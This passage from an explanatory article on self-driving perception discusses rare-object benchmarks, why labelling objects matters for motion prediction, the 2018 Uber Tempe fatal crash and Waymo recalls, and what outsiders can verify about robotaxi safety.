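*SearchAD* criticises both benchmarks for choosing scenes in advance. Its rare classes are often about ten times less frequent than CODA's. This matters most for false alarms. Suppose a detector finds half of all unusual objects and raises one false alarm per 100 images:

- **With one unusual object per image:** 100 images give 50 correct detections and one false alarm, so precision is 98%.
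- **With one unusual object per 1,000 images:** 100,000 images give 50 correct detections and 1,000 false alarms, so precision is under 5%.

Recall is 50% in both cases. CODA uses recall, so it avoids this distortion, but its results still depend on how its objects were chosen. The scenes from ONCE favour objects that the laser method could find and an existing detector missed. Small and low objects are probably too scarce in them, while objects that confuse detectors are too common. RetinaNet's recall was 10.2% on the ONCE scenes and 12.8% on all of CODA.

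*SearchAD* also found inconsistent category names in a preview release of OpenAD, which had separate labels for "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone". A multimodal model had suggested the names. It was right for about 90% of the objects before people checked them, and for about 65% of 30 deliberately difficult examples. Comparing names by similarity should reduce the harm from synonyms, but a strict threshold of 0.9 could still reject a reasonable answer.

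### What the category adds

In an earlier version of *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a car needs an accurate description of an object to judge whether they could collide, whether the object might suddenly move, and whether the surrounding area is closed to traffic. These are good reasons to name the object even when the car has already detected that something occupies the space.

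A parked auto-rickshaw and a concrete block are both stationary obstacles. If the auto-rickshaw pulls out at one metre per second squared, it will move 4.5 metres in three seconds. An automated vehicle can anticipate that the auto-rickshaw might move from its category, but not from its past motion.

The category also affects how much room the car should leave. Suppose a car 2.1 metres wide leaves 1.5 metres beside a cyclist and 0.3 metres beside a bollard. It needs a gap of 3.6 metres to pass the cyclist and 2.4 metres to pass the bollard. Treating every unnamed object as a cyclist would be safe, but the car would stop at many gaps it could easily pass through.

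Some things that fill space are harmless, such as steam or a drifting plastic bag, so the car also has to judge what a collision would do. In May 2024, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a crash. The map had no hard road edge beside the pole, the pole was in the car's intended path, nothing else nearby made the car steer away, and the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". The system must have registered the pole in some form to score it, so marking the space as filled would not have been enough.

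A car must also stay out of some unoccupied space. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. An occupancy grid would show a lane behind a row of cones as empty road. The car's software must treat cones as a possible lane closure and a police officer's raised hand as an instruction to stop.

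Similarly, a car can avoid hitting a school bus without identifying it as one, but it must interpret the bus's signals correctly to protect children who may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but started moving again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

A car can handle unidentified objects more safely if its software assumes that they may move and predicts their paths from their measured motion. The importance of naming an object therefore depends partly on how the software handles objects it hasn't identified. The crash in Tempe is the best-documented example of software handling one poorly.

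### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct what the driving system had done. The system's labels were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other".

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
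| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. The wrong labels were so harmful because of how the software used them to forecast her path. Every time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It treated any "other" object as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It also had no built-in expectation that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although it could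 predict such a crossing from the motion of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian.

The software could have forecast her path better from her measured positions, without any label. She entered the lane next to the car's about 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's own lane 2.4 seconds later. That first lane was 4.1 metres wide, so she was moving at roughly 1.7 metres per second. If the software had kept her earlier positions and extended them in a straight line, it would probably have predicted that she was about to cross the car's path.

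The car could still have stopped at that point. It was travelling at 72 kilometres per hour, about 74 metres from the point of impact, and would have needed about 42 metres to stop without braking harder than its software allowed. But the system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms.

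The forecast was one of several failures. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to stop holding back emergency braking. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's simulation of the new software using sensor data from the crash. The software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from the better label and how much from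 the better forecast.

### The towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup while a tow truck was pulling it backwards. The tow truck was in the central turning lane, but the pickup was at an angle and partly in the next lane. The first Waymo car came from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

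In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo describes the defect as a wrong prediction of the towed pickup's future motion. The recall covered 444 driving systems, all of which Waymo had updated by 12 January 2024. The report mentions no failure to detect the pickup, but it does not give the label the system had assigned, so classification may or may not have contributed.

It also gives no technical cause for the wrong prediction, but such an error could arise if the software assumes that vehicles move roughly in the direction they are pointing. If a towed pickup is angled 20 degrees from the lane and moves along the lane at 10 metres per second, a forecast along the pickup's own axis would be 6.8 metres too far to the side after two seconds. The software could then expect the lane to be clear when the pickup was still in it.

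Even the correct label, "pickup", might not have helped here. The car needed either to recognise the two vehicles as a combination or to detect that the pickup was moving straight ahead, regardless of its angle. Like a loaded scooter, the pair was an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. This crash and the one in Tempe suggest that a forecast should rely on an object's observed motion when that conflicts with what its category would predict. Categories remain most useful before an object starts to move.

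### Public datasets and private fleets

A poor score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how a commercial fleet performs. A robotaxi can rely on its company's private recordings, radar, detailed maps and several overlapping programs. Even to filter familiar objects out of CODA, Li and colleagues used a detector trained on a private dataset with millions of scenes.

The original Waymo Open Dataset has about 6.4 hours of recordings. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. If an average ride lasts ten minutes, one day of rides totals about 8,500 hours, more than 1,300 times the length of the dataset.

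A large private collection of driving data does not prove that a vehicle is safe either. Uber's test fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The recordings could not help as long as the software did not account for such crossings.

### New cities and what outsiders can check

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) puts Waymo in 15 US cities by August and reports that its cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for. The company presents its November recalls as a normal part of improving the system as it moves into more complex environments. In Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), a spokesperson also says Waymo's data confirms that it is making roads safer.

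That claim and the reports of new problems can both be true. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that contrasted Waymo's low rate of serious crashes with disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. An average crash rate can hide poor handling of a rare road user, much as mAP can hide poor detection of a rare class. If one in 1,000 rides involved a close encounter with a wheelchair user, and the car mishandled 1% of these, one in 100,000 rides would include a mishandled encounter, or about 15 in California in a month like September 2026. Most of these might end without a crash, so they would not appear in crash reports.

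Outsiders can check some things without the company's help:

| Public evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recall reports | The defect, the number of vehicles and when Waymo updated them | Usually the technical cause |
| Crash reports | Collisions and injuries | Near misses and objects the car detected late |
| State ride data | How much the fleet is used | Which road users it met |
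| Videos and police accounts | What the car did in one case | How often it happens |

Recall reports can also show whether a fix worked. Wilkins reports at least eight cases of Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but three more cars entered lanes closed with cones a few days later. Outsiders could see that the first fix wasn't enough, but they couldn't tell whether the cars had missed the cones or misunderstood them.

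None of these sources gives detection rates for wheelchairs, pushcarts or loaded scooters. To measure them, an outside tester would need the fleet's logs or staged encounters on a test track.

There is even less evidence from places with many region-specific vehicles. No robotaxi company appears to have published safety results from streets full of three-wheelers or dense motorcycle traffic. That may change, since The Star also reports that Malaysia, where motorcycles are very common, was preparing its roads and laws for self-driving vehicles by the end of 2026. A company starting there could publish figures that a good safety record from Phoenix or San Francisco can't provide: how often its cars detect motorcycles in time, broken down by passengers and load, and how often a human has to intervene.
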